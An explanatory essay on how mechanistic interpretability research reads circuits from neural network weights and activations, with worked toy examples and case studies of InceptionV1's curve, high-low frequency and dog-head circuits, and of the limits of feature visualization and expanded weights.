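# From reading weights to patching activations as evidence for neural circuits

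## What counts as evidence for a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as detecting a curve in a photograph. Circuits are central to mechanistic interpretability, which Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines as reverse engineering a network's learned weights into algorithms that a person can understand. The circuits programme goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues at OpenAI reported that they could read such algorithms from the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers who later looked for circuits in language models mostly ran the model on chosen inputs, overwrote some of its internal values, and measured how the output changed. Two people who each report a circuit may therefore be reporting different things.

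### Weights, activations and features

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. It does this in layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from the layer before and puts out one number, its activation. To get there it multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinearity. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols:

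activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training fixes the weights, and from then on they are the same for every input. The activations change with each input.

Image classifiers like InceptionV1 rely on convolution, in which a layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A neuron that responds to a curve in the top left corner therefore responds to the same curve anywhere else. In a 5×5 convolution, the connection from one earlier neuron to one later neuron is a grid of 25 weights. If the upper left weight is positive, the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires a little up and to the left, and if the weight is negative, it inhibits it. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes all the weights between two such layers as a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output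 neuron. Choosing one input neuron and one output neuron leaves a two-dimensional grid that can be viewed as an image. Distill, the online journal that published the circuits work, put InceptionV1 at around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to try to study them one by one.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear or a curve at a certain angle. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. More generally, the network represents a feature as a direction, which is a fixed combination of the neurons in a layer (such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another). The term remains hard to define. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, objects to calling every function of the input a feature, because a detector for "car or cat" would then count just as much as a detector for cars. Restricting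 the term to properties that people can articulate is too narrow, because it excludes features that humans don't understand.

Under the 2020 definition, a circuit is a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. If the features are single neurons in adjacent layers, the edge is the weight that joins them. If they are directions n₁ and n₂, the edge is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the layers. This is the sum of all the neuron-to-neuron weights, each multiplied by its two neurons' components in the two directions.

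Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several seemingly unrelated features. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find no property that all three share. They explained such neurons by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In one layer of InceptionV1 they found a neuron that detected cars and little else, and in the next layer the network had spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey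 of the field, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They point to work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

### The three claims of 2020

*Zoom In* made three claims and called all of them speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The paper reported only anecdotal evidence for universality and did not treat its possible failure as fatal to the programme.

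Of the claims in "Zoom In", the one about circuits mattered most for later work. Every neuron in InceptionV1 is a weighted sum of neurons in the layer before, followed by a ReLU, so someone who knows what the neurons on both sides respond to should be able to make sense of the weights between them. "Zoom In" reports orderly and often symmetrical structure in those weights. Training selects weights for getting labels right, not for being understandable to people, and the researchers had roughly expected a mess. Their leading example was a family of curve detectors, whose incoming weights themselves trace out a curve. Once one understands which features a weight connects, they wrote, the individual number becomes meaningful, and one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights".

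They also acknowledged that a claim about one circuit covers far less than a claim about the whole model's behaviour, since the circuits they studied usually had fewer than a dozen features. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits.

### What "readable" can mean

The appeal of reading weights rather than testing the network on many inputs comes from a comparison with computer programs. Voss and colleagues liken the weights to a program's compiled instructions. Olah extends the comparison, likening the activations to the program's memory and the architecture to the processor that runs it. A network can have far too many possible inputs to test them all. Even a ten-by-ten image whose pixels are only black or white can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, about 10³⁰. Programs can have just as many inputs, but programmers can still understand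 them because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does, but they are useful for this purpose only if people can understand them.

That "if" covers at least three standards. The strictest requires that someone can recover the algorithm from the file of weights alone, with no images and no way to run the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies almost exactly this situation. A language model receives a network's weights as text and cannot run the network, a task the paper likens to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

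A more modest standard is that the weights are enough once somebody has named the features at both ends. Olah gives the example of the program line y = x + 5, which means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Voss and colleagues likewise say that weights "in a vacuum" are not very interesting, so they label each neuron with an image that strongly excites it, as a kind of automatic variable name. Producing that image requires running the network, so this standard relies on activations to name the features and on weights to work out the algorithm.

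The loosest standard requires only that a person can follow the mechanism, whatever data or experiments went into finding it. Current definitions tend toward this standard. Barez and colleagues still define a circuit as a subgraph, but its nodes may be whole components of the model, and its edges represent "information flow", whereas in 2020 the edges were the weights themselves. Their survey also requires a feature's activation to be causally relevant to the concept it represents, so that raising or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour. The 2020 glossary had no such condition.

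The phrase about reading algorithms off the weights belongs to the middle standard when read with the sentence before it. Showing that bare weights look like noise therefore doesn't refute the claim, nor does finding a circuit by experimenting on a running model confirm it. Polysemanticity does threaten it, because no single name describes a polysemantic neuron. Olah and colleagues calculated that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

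### Weight, activation, attribution and intervention

The evidence for a circuit consists of four kinds of number, whatever standard one adopts. They are easy to confuse, but a network with two inputs and one neuron is enough to show how they differ.

Suppose the neuron is a crude car detector. One input comes from a wheel detector, with weight 5, and the other from a window detector, with weight 1. The bias is −2. On a photograph of a house the wheel detector is silent (its activation is 0) and the window detector has activation 3, so the total is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 and the neuron puts out 1. On a photograph of a bicycle the wheel detector has activation 2 and the window detector is silent. The total is 10 + 0 − 2 = 8, and the neuron puts out 8. (It is not a good car detector.)

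| | House: wheel | House: window | Bicycle: wheel | Bicycle: window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Activation | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Attribution (weight × activation) | 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Change in output if the input is set to 0 | 0 | −1 | −8 | 0 |
| Change in output if the input rises by 1 | +5 | +1 | +5 | +1 |

The weights are the same for both photographs, and from them alone we can work out what the neuron does on every possible input. It fires exactly when five times the wheel activation plus the window activation exceeds 2, a rule that no number of photographs could establish. But we can't tell from the weights alone which connections matter on a given photograph. The wheel connection is five times as strong as the window connection, yet it has no effect on the house photograph because the wheel activation there is zero.

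A connection may do nothing on any photograph if its source is never active when its target matters. This happens in trained models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines the direct connections from the word fragment "IN" to the fragments the model might predict next. The largest favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A reader who ranked the connections by size would start with one that can only make the model's predictions worse.

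Activations have the opposite limitation, because each one describes the network's response to a single input. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) identifies this as the major weakness of visualizing activations. An activation also doesn't show how the next layer uses it. If the window detector has an activation of 3, it contributes 30 to the input of a neuron that gives it a weight of 10, but nothing to a neuron that gives it a weight of 0.

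Attribution combines weights and activations, so it is also specific to a particular input. How much it agrees with the weights alone is an empirical question. *Circuit Insights* (2025) examined a language model feature that is active on variants of the word "all". It compared the feature's strongest connections by weight with the connections that contributed on one prompt, "The team completed all". Two strong upstream connections appeared in both analyses, while others appeared only because of earlier words in the prompt. One feature and one prompt cannot show how common such agreement is.

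An attribution also does not show what would happen if the input were different. In the table, the window detector contributes 3 to the total on the house, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 1, because the total drops from 1 to −2 and the ReLU turns negative totals into zero. Finding the effect of a change requires making the change or calculating its result through the nonlinearity.

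Making the change is an intervention, and it provides the causal evidence that the other three numbers lack. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the standard as altering one internal quantity and nothing else, then checking whether the output moves in the direction the claim predicts. The result depends on the alteration chosen. Setting the wheel input to zero on the house has no effect, but setting it to 2, its value on the bicycle, raises the output from 1 to 11. The first result alone could wrongly suggest that the wheel connection is irrelevant. Copying a value from one run into another, as in the second case, is called activation patching and is widely used in later research on language models. *The Weight of Silence* therefore treats a single type of intervention as weak evidence and applies six types to the chess-playing model it studies.

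Olah and colleagues proposed that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. In their view, this test makes claims about circuits falsifiable, and for small enough circuits the prediction can be made by mathematical reasoning. Editing a weight is also a narrower intervention than changing an activation. In a larger network, silencing the wheel detector would disturb every later neuron that takes input from it, while setting its weight into the car detector to zero would remove only that connection, on all inputs.

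If we change the car detector's wheel weight from 5 to −5, someone who understands the detector will predict that its output falls from 8 to 0 on the bicycle and stays at 1 on the house. The house is a poor test of this understanding, because someone who had the original sign of the wheel weight wrong, or who thought the neuron ignored wheels, would also correctly predict no change there.

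## Reading curve and frequency detectors from the weights of InceptionV1, 2020 to 2021

The toy car detector had labelled inputs. In InceptionV1, only the first layer does, because its inputs are the red, green and blue values of the pixels. In every other layer, the researchers had to work out what the neurons respond to before they could interpret the weights. Olah's slides for a talk on convolutional networks, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, therefore divide the work into understanding every neuron correctly and then understanding the weights between them. By then his group estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with roughly 80 per cent coverage in the early layers.

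### From named neurons to a grid of weights

The neurons' names come mainly from feature visualization and dataset examples. Feature visualization starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one neuron's activation. Each change is made because it raises the activation, so the finished image shows something that causes the neuron to fire, not just something that tends to accompany its firing. Dataset examples are the training images that activate the neuron most.

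Researchers use both dataset examples and feature visualization because each can mislead. In his slides, Olah discusses neuron 409 of layer mixed4b, whose dataset examples suggest a dog head detector. But a detector for snouts, or for a kind of fur that grows only on the head, would pick out much the same photographs. The feature visualization contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly like a face, which favours the dog head interpretation. Even so, Olah (2023) says in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that real confidence takes a much more detailed investigation.

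Once the neurons in both layers have names, the researcher picks a neuron in the later layer and ranks the neurons in the earlier layer by the size of their weights to it. The researcher keeps those with the largest weights and looks at the grid of weights for each pair, with the two neurons' names beside it.

The weights of a car detector in the middle layers are hard to interpret without knowing what its input neurons detect. Its weights from a wheel detector are positive towards the bottom of the grid, and its weights from a window detector are positive towards the top. *Visualizing Weights* also describes slicing the same array by position, which means taking the weights from all the input neurons at one position and running feature visualization on the combination. For the car neuron, this gives window-like images in the upper positions and wheel-like images in the lower ones. The method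 gives a quick overview but fails where a single position responds to several unrelated things.

### The curve circuit in mixed3b

The best-studied example is a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They fire slightly more if the two sides of the curve differ in colour. Other neurons nearby respond to circles, spirals or S-shapes, but Olah and colleagues don't count those as curve detectors because a curve is only one component of what those neurons detect.

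Most of the input to these curve detectors comes from line detectors and smaller, cruder curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each pair of neurons. The network first reduces mixed3a to fewer channels with a 1×1 convolution, so the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights to get this grid, ignoring the ReLU between them. When an early and a late curve detector have the same orientation, the grid contains a curve of strong positive weights surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The weights along the curve are negative if the detectors have opposite orientations.

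In a made-up version, the late neuron detects arches (∩). It takes input from an early arch detector and an early cup detector (∪), and its bias is −2.

```
from the early arch detector      from the early cup detector

  0    2    2    2    0             0   -2   -2   -2    0
  2   -1   -1   -1    2            -2    0    0    0   -2
 -1    0    0    0   -1             0    0    0    0    0
  0    0    0    0    0             0    0    0    0    0
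  0    0    0    0    0             0    0    0    0    0
```

Suppose a large arch lies exactly along the 2s. Each short stretch of it is a gentle arch, so the early arch detector has activation 1 at all five positions, while the early cup detector has activation 0. The total is 5 × 2 − 2 = 8, so the late neuron outputs 8. If the image instead contains a cup whose lowest part touches the middle of the top row and whose sides rise out of the grid, the early cup detector has activation 1 at three positions. The total is then 3 × (−2) − 2 = −8, which the ReLU turns into 0.

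A straight horizontal line along the top row shows why the negative weights are useful. The cup alone doesn't, because the neuron would output 0 even with no input. If the line excites both early detectors weakly, at 0.5 in every position of that row, the arch grid contributes 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the cup grid contributes −3, so the neuron outputs 0. Without the cup grid, the total would be 3 − 2 = 1, and the neuron would fire at a straight line.

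Olah and colleagues call this pattern a search for "tangent curves". At each point where a large curve would pass, the weights are positive for a small curve of similar orientation. In the real grids, if the early detector is tilted a little relative to the late one, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve it lines up with better. A left-tilted early detector would have stronger positive weights at the left end of the arch.

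Turning both toy grids a quarter-turn clockwise puts the 2s down the right-hand side. Fed by early detectors turned the same way, they give a detector for curves that bulge to the right. In InceptionV1 the weights do turn like this from one member of the family to the next. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use the term equivariance for this, meaning that a change to the input, such as rotating it, has the same effect as exchanging the neurons for their rotated counterparts. In the weights it takes the form

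W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where a and b are an earlier and a later neuron at particular positions, and T rotates both their positions and the orientations they detect. Only the angle between the two neurons matters, not the orientation of either. If ten early detectors fed ten late ones, a reader would face 100 grids, but under an exact version of this rule only ten would differ by more than a rotation.

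The rule holds only approximately, and the published illustration makes it look more exact than it is. It shows four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, which the authors say they chose for their clean weights and even spacing. Some families are also missing rotated copies. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that fill such gaps, none of which was visible as a single neuron. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

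### Seven arguments for calling them curve detectors

Any interpretation of these grids depends on whether the neurons they connect detect what their names suggest. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that the mixed3b family detects curves, three of which are based on weights. ImageNet, in the table, is the collection of labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1.

| Argument | Finding | Evidence |
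|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimizing an image for one of the neurons reliably produces a curve | Activations |
| Dataset examples | ImageNet images that excite the neuron strongly contain curves at the expected angle; moderate activations go with flawed or off-angle curves | Activations |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite the neuron near its own orientation; straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly | Activations |
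| Joint tuning | As an image rotates, one neuron gradually falls silent and its neighbour starts to fire | Activations |
| Implementation | The incoming weights form an algorithm for detecting curves | Weights |
| Use | The outgoing weights lead to detectors of circles, spirals and 3D curvature, which use the curves as expected | Weights |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand on the same plan produce similar neurons | Weights, checked against activations |

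Several of the activation arguments are standard in visual neuroscience, and they make a good case that curves cause these neurons to fire. But a neuron could pass all four tests and still have a rare second trigger that nobody tried, perhaps a texture. The incoming weights help because the image can affect the neuron only through them, so a second trigger must leave some trace in them.

Olah and colleagues saw no sign among the large weights that other stimuli excite the neurons. But they also found many small weights whose role they didn't understand, and enough small weights acting together could have the same effect as one large weight. Their conclusion allows for this, because they claim only that any other stimuli that excite the neurons must be rare or must excite them only weakly. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges more openly that examining all the small weights is impractical and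 that it is unknown how much of the explanation they contain.

Deeper in the network, testing a detector with artificial images gets harder, but displaying the weights into it does not. Curve detectors are easy to test with drawings, but testing a dog head detector in the same way takes a 3D model of a dog, rendered from many angles.

### Writing the circuit by hand

The handwritten circuit is the most demanding of the seven tests, and it has its own article. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) call the result, which was never trained, an "artificial artificial neural network". According to Olah's slides, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, building up to curve detectors.

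Rohin Shah writes in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, that the network has around 50,000 parameters and that one author set their values without looking at the original. In his account, the network starts from Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle and appear in the first layer of most vision networks. These combine into proto-lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into the final curve detectors. At every stage, a neuron gets positive weights along the tangent of the shape it is meant to detect. Each family consists of rotated copies of roughly one neuron, and Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50. The symmetry also partly explains how a small program could set so many parameters.

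To compare the handmade neurons with the natural ones, the researchers drew plain artificial curves, varied their radius and orientation, and measured how strongly each neuron responded. Cammarata and colleagues report that the handmade neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. *Zoom In* had said that they "significantly mimic" them. Shah notes that the handmade detectors, unlike the originals, aren't robust to colour and texture.

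The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm the researchers described is enough to produce curve detection of roughly the right kind on simple stimuli, and that they understood it well enough to write it down as numbers. If they had misread the sign of the connections between opposite orientations, or the direction in which the weights turn, the error should have shown up in the copy.

Similar behaviour can't establish that the original network uses the same mechanism, because different weights can give much the same responses to a set of drawn curves. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from the resemblance between the handmade weights and the trained ones, which is the implementation argument again. The failure on colour and texture also suggests that the written-down algorithm leaves out some of what the natural neurons do, possibly among those small weights.

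Olah's slides describe the work as a "clean room" reimplementation, which slightly overstates its independence. In software, the term usually means that the programmers never saw the code they were replacing. Olah, who built the first version of the handmade network, didn't copy the values from InceptionV1, but he had been studying how its weights implement its neurons since 2018 and knew the design in detail. This was a fair way to test his own understanding, and perhaps the only fair way. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because someone working only from the verbal description might have made different choices.

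In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called writing the weights by hand a very high standard of understanding. He also said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood probably had 50,000 parameters. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many.

### Two factors behind fifteen frequency detectors

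People would expect an image classifier to detect curves, and that expectation can influence what they find in the weights. High-low frequency detectors are a useful check because nobody was looking for them. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture (high spatial frequency) on one side and smooth texture (low frequency) on the other. A typical trigger is a sharp object, such as the lattice of a microphone, in front of a blurred background. But the neurons also fire at the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, where no object ends, so they don't detect only object boundaries.

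Like the curve family, these neurons each respond most strongly to one orientation and together cover all orientations. A network could produce this in at least two ways. The earlier neurons might already be oriented, each responding to a texture change in a certain direction, and the later neurons might inherit those orientations. Or the earlier neurons might respond to fine or smooth texture in any direction, with the orientation arising only from where the later neuron places its positive and negative weights. The two designs could behave identically on every test image, but their weights would differ.

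Schubert and colleagues examined the weights from the preceding layer, conv2d2, into neuron 110 of mixed3a. Most of the input neurons either excited it on the left and inhibited it on the right, or did the reverse. They found the same two groups of input neurons for the other detectors in the family, with the weights arranged at a different angle for each detector. One group responds to fine textures in general and the other to smooth ones, as the second design requires.

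They confirmed the grouping with a form of non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by products of a few simpler lists. Write Wₖ(p, c) for the weight into detector k from input neuron c at grid position p. The approximation is

Wₖ(p, c) ≈ Sₖ,₁(p) · C₁(c) + Sₖ,₂(p) · C₂(c)

C₁ and C₂ list how strongly each input neuron belongs to each group, and all the detectors share them. Each detector has its own pair of spatial grids, Sₖ,₁ and Sₖ,₂. The entries of C can't be negative, so each factor is a group of neurons acting together rather than a contrast between groups. The entries of S can have either sign, since the same group excites a detector in one place and inhibits it in another. The researchers call the factorization one-sided because only C has to be non-negative.

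With 100 input neurons (a round number for illustration) and 3×3 grids, fifteen detectors have 15 × 100 × 9 = 13,500 weights. The factored version has 200 entries in C and 15 × 2 × 9 = 270 in S, a total of only 470.

For a detector of fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right, the spatial grids might look like this:

```
high-frequency factor        low-frequency factor

  1    0   -1                 -1    0    1
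  2    0   -2                 -2    0    2
  1    0   -1                 -1    0    1
```

If the left column of the image patch is busy and the right column is smooth, the high-frequency factor contributes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the low-frequency factor another 4, for a total of 8. The mirror image of the patch gives −8, so the neuron does not fire. A patch that is busy all over gives 4 − 4 = 0. Schubert and colleagues noticed the 1-2-1 pattern in the real weights, and it reminded them of the Sobel filter, a classic edge detector in image processing.

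A two-factor factorization returns two factors whatever weights it receives, so the researchers checked the result. Feature visualization produced generic images, one for each factor, with one busy and the other smooth. The researchers then showed the network artificial textures of varying frequency and angle. The factors responded to frequency but mostly not to angle.

InceptionV1's architecture might also have contributed to the result. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, the network reduces its channels with a 1×1 convolution before applying a 3×3 one, which already resembles a factorization. Schubert and colleagues raised this concern and repeated the analysis on three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. They recovered one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor from each. The 1×1 bottleneck can't be the whole explanation, since similar factors appeared even in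 models without it.

One input neuron, 181 of conv2d2, didn't fit neatly because it responds to contrasts of texture and so has some spatial structure of its own. If it passed that structure on to detector 70, the weights between them should have formed a solid positive stripe down the middle of the grid. Instead, they looked like the weights of an ordinary neuron in the high-frequency group, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall. Although it concerns a single neuron, this is one of the more persuasive readings in the series because the researchers could say what the weights would look like under the rival account before checking them.

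*Visualizing Weights* warns that factors can themselves be polysemantic, and that describing every neuron in terms of different factors makes it hard to understand the whole model. For example, in the next layer up, mixed3b, eight of the twenty neurons most strongly connected to high-low frequency detectors help to detect boundaries, and these mostly respond regardless of which side has the higher frequency. Basic factorization of a boundary detector's weights therefore puts opposite-facing frequency detectors into one component that is hard to analyse.

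### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet has about a hundred kinds of dog, so many of InceptionV1's neurons respond to dogs. One circuit detects dog heads across four layers. In the first three layers, Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, each inhibiting the other at every step. Neurons in the fourth layer respond to a head facing either way. The researchers call this pattern "unioning over cases".

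The grids show where each part has to be. The right-facing head detector excites the neuron for a right-facing head with a neck only on the right side of the grid, where the head would be relative to the neck. The left-facing pathway mirrors this. When the pathways join, their regions of excitation extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads end up at the same point.

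Mutual inhibition followed by a union can act like the logical operation XOR ("one or the other but not both"). Let L and R be the evidence, from 0 to 1, for a left-facing and a right-facing head in the same place. After each has inhibited the other, the pathways carry max(0, L − R) and max(0, R − L), which add up to |L − R|. A clear head in either direction gives 1, but equal evidence for both gives 0. The real neurons certainly don't follow this formula exactly, but Olah and colleagues report that the circuit has some XOR-like properties.

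The position-specific weights and the inhibition between pathways are evidence that the network does more than detect eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the neighbourhood, in any arrangement. That simpler design would also recognize heads facing both ways, without separate pathways, and would give the same result on most photographs of dogs. Olah and colleagues add that more direct connections run from detectors for parts of the head to the later head detectors, bypassing the left and right pathways.

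Because of those bypasses, the grids alone can't show how much the network depends on the circuit. Olah's slides report that when the right-facing head-and-neck detector was dropped, the network misclassified animals facing right, so the direct connections evidently didn't make up for the loss. If the reading is correct, animals facing left should mostly keep their labels, because their pathway is still intact. That prediction matters just as much, since removing almost any important animal detector might cause errors on animals facing right.

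## What the InceptionV1 readings took from data and what they missed

The readings of curves, texture borders and dog heads all relied on neuron names that came from running the network on images. If a name is wrong, the weights are still correct, but a reader will misunderstand what they compute. For example, if the wheel detector in the toy car circuit fired for any dark circle, its weight of 5 would still be correct, but the neuron it feeds would not be even a crude car detector.

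The researchers checked some names more carefully than others. They spent months on the curve family, but *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* acknowledges that many neurons received only a few minutes of inspection and that many of the families it sorts them into are "categories of convenience".

### Names taken from optimized images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how badly a feature visualization can mislead. They modified InceptionV1 so that the pictures of its output units had nothing to do with how those units treat photographs. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. The researchers added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one, and three more units:

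B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = max(0, B + C)

Here k is a large constant. On a photograph E is 1, so B outputs zero and A copies the feather unit. During feature visualization E is 0, so C outputs zero and A copies the donut unit. Anyone naming A from its visualization will call it a donut detector, although it does not respond to donuts in photographs. Adding such a circuit to every output unit lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In ResNet-50, all 512 units of one layer were made to produce nearly the same visualization, with no loss of accuracy.

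Nobody had tampered with the original InceptionV1, so this shows only what is possible. (The weights would also reveal the trick, since A has a path from the donut unit.) Geirhos and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the unmodified network. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by a class's feature visualization with those caused by photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third.

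They also proved a limit on what can be inferred from such images. A visualization finds the input on which a unit is most active, but little can be inferred from a function's highest and lowest points about its values elsewhere. For any rule that predicts a unit's activations from those two points, some network has the same two points but makes the rule's worst error at least half the unit's range, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint.

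The result of the test on the unmodified network doesn't transfer directly to the curve detectors. The test used output units, because their correct names are known in advance, while a curve detector sits in the fifth layer and responds to something much simpler. The theorem applies to any unit, but only if the visualization is the only evidence available.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, had already raised the worry that a neuron might behave differently below its maximum activation. They studied neuron 379 of mixed3b at every level of activation. Without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images. The labels separated cleanly by activation. But the neuron fires on only 11 per cent of image patches, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases had no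 curve that he could see. When images were weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output.

The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. To check, they computed which neurons in the previous layer had made neuron 379 fire on each image, then generated a picture that would excite those neurons. The pictures contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed; he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. This is the weakest part of the defence, because the pictures are feature visualizations, so the researchers used the disputed method to settle cases where the neuron fired but Cammarata saw no curve.

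Drawn curves are better evidence because they are made without the network. Some raised the neurons' activation to 24 standard deviations above average. The drawings also showed that "curve detector" is an inexact name, since the neurons respond partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations and to angles with one side along the curve's tangent. Barely visible changes in a curve can change the response by several standard deviations.

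Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. The work on curve detectors meets that standard fairly well. Interpretations of neurons that researchers studied for only a few minutes each may not, and any errors in them carry over into a circuit reading that relies on many such neurons.

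### Where multiplied weights cancel

Reading weights one layer at a time becomes laborious when the interesting neurons are several layers apart. The researchers' shortcut was expanded weights, which they got by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers and ignoring the nonlinearities between them. In practice they took gradients through the model after replacing each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one. (A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly.)

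The shortcut can simplify a circuit. Neuron 208 of mixed3b takes its strongest inputs from five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights one layer further back show that together these inputs detect an absence of colour in the centre.

It fails when the nonlinearity matters. Suppose a neuron should fire at a boundary, whichever side of it has the finer texture. Let *left* and *right* be the amounts of fine texture on the two sides:

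A = max(0, left − right)

B = max(0, right − left)

output = A + B

The output is |left − right|, so it depends only on the two inputs. The left input's expanded weight is 1 × 1 = 1 through A and −1 × 1 = −1 through B, for a total of 0. The total for the right input is also 0, so someone reading only the expanded weights would conclude that neither input affects the output.

| left | right | A | B | output | gradient for left | gradient for right |
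|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

*Visualizing Weights* reports this failure at neuron 345 of mixed3b, a boundary detector. High-low frequency detectors facing either way excite it. Neuron 89 of conv2d2, two layers back, strongly influences those detectors, but its influence nearly disappears in the expanded weights. The simplified formula for the dog-head circuit has the same form as the toy example, so expanded weights across that circuit would cancel too.

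A reader can recover the algorithm exactly from the individual layers' weights by reading the three lines above, with names for A and B. The method fails when it skips A and B. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that removing the nonlinearities is "not a great approximation" of the model's behaviour, and it keeps positive and negative influences separate. For the toy neuron, keeping them separate would give +1 and −1 instead of 0, but it would not show when each applies.

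Voss and colleagues propose three remedies, which they left for a later article. The first is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons, which is +1 for either input here. The second is to take the gradient on a particular example, as in the table. The third is to collect gradients over many examples and factor them into the main cases. Averaging them would not help, because the two rows of the table average to zero. Taking the gradient on an example gives the right answer for that example, but it requires data. By February 2021, the researchers who read algorithms off weights were already proposing to use data wherever a reading had to pass through a nonlinearity.

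Most of the published grids, including those for the curve and frequency circuits, cross a 1×1 bottleneck, and the multiplied-out weights leave out its ReLU. The researchers preferred to skip over bottleneck neurons because they are often polysemantic. But if an early detector inhibits a bottleneck neuron that is already silent, the grid shows an effect that doesn't occur in the running network. Tests with drawn curves run the whole network, including the ReLU, so they support the claim that the neurons detect curves, but they don't show that the grids describe exactly how the neurons do it.

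### Small weights and neurons with several meanings

Whether the curve reading could safely ignore its many small weights depends on their signs. A thousand inputs with activation 1 and weights of magnitude 0.01 contribute a total of 10 if all the weights are positive. If the signs are random, the total typically has a magnitude of only about 0.3.

Polysemantic neurons are one reason the signs of small weights might not be random. Suppose a neuron X fires for both cars and cats, and excites a later car detector Y with weight 1. Y would then also fire for cats, but the network could correct this with ten small weights of −0.1 from neurons for whiskers, fur, paws and other cat parts. A reader who keeps only the large weight concludes that Y responds to both cars and cats, and misses the small weights that make Y a useful car detector. Voss and colleagues suspected something like this when they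 wrote that polysemantic neurons suggest an important and subtle story among the small weights.

The large weight is also ambiguous. Its value of 1 means both that cars excite Y and that cats excite Y, but only the first effect has a purpose, and we can't tell from the value which one training selected it for. If each neuron had five meanings, we would have to distinguish among 25 such connections.

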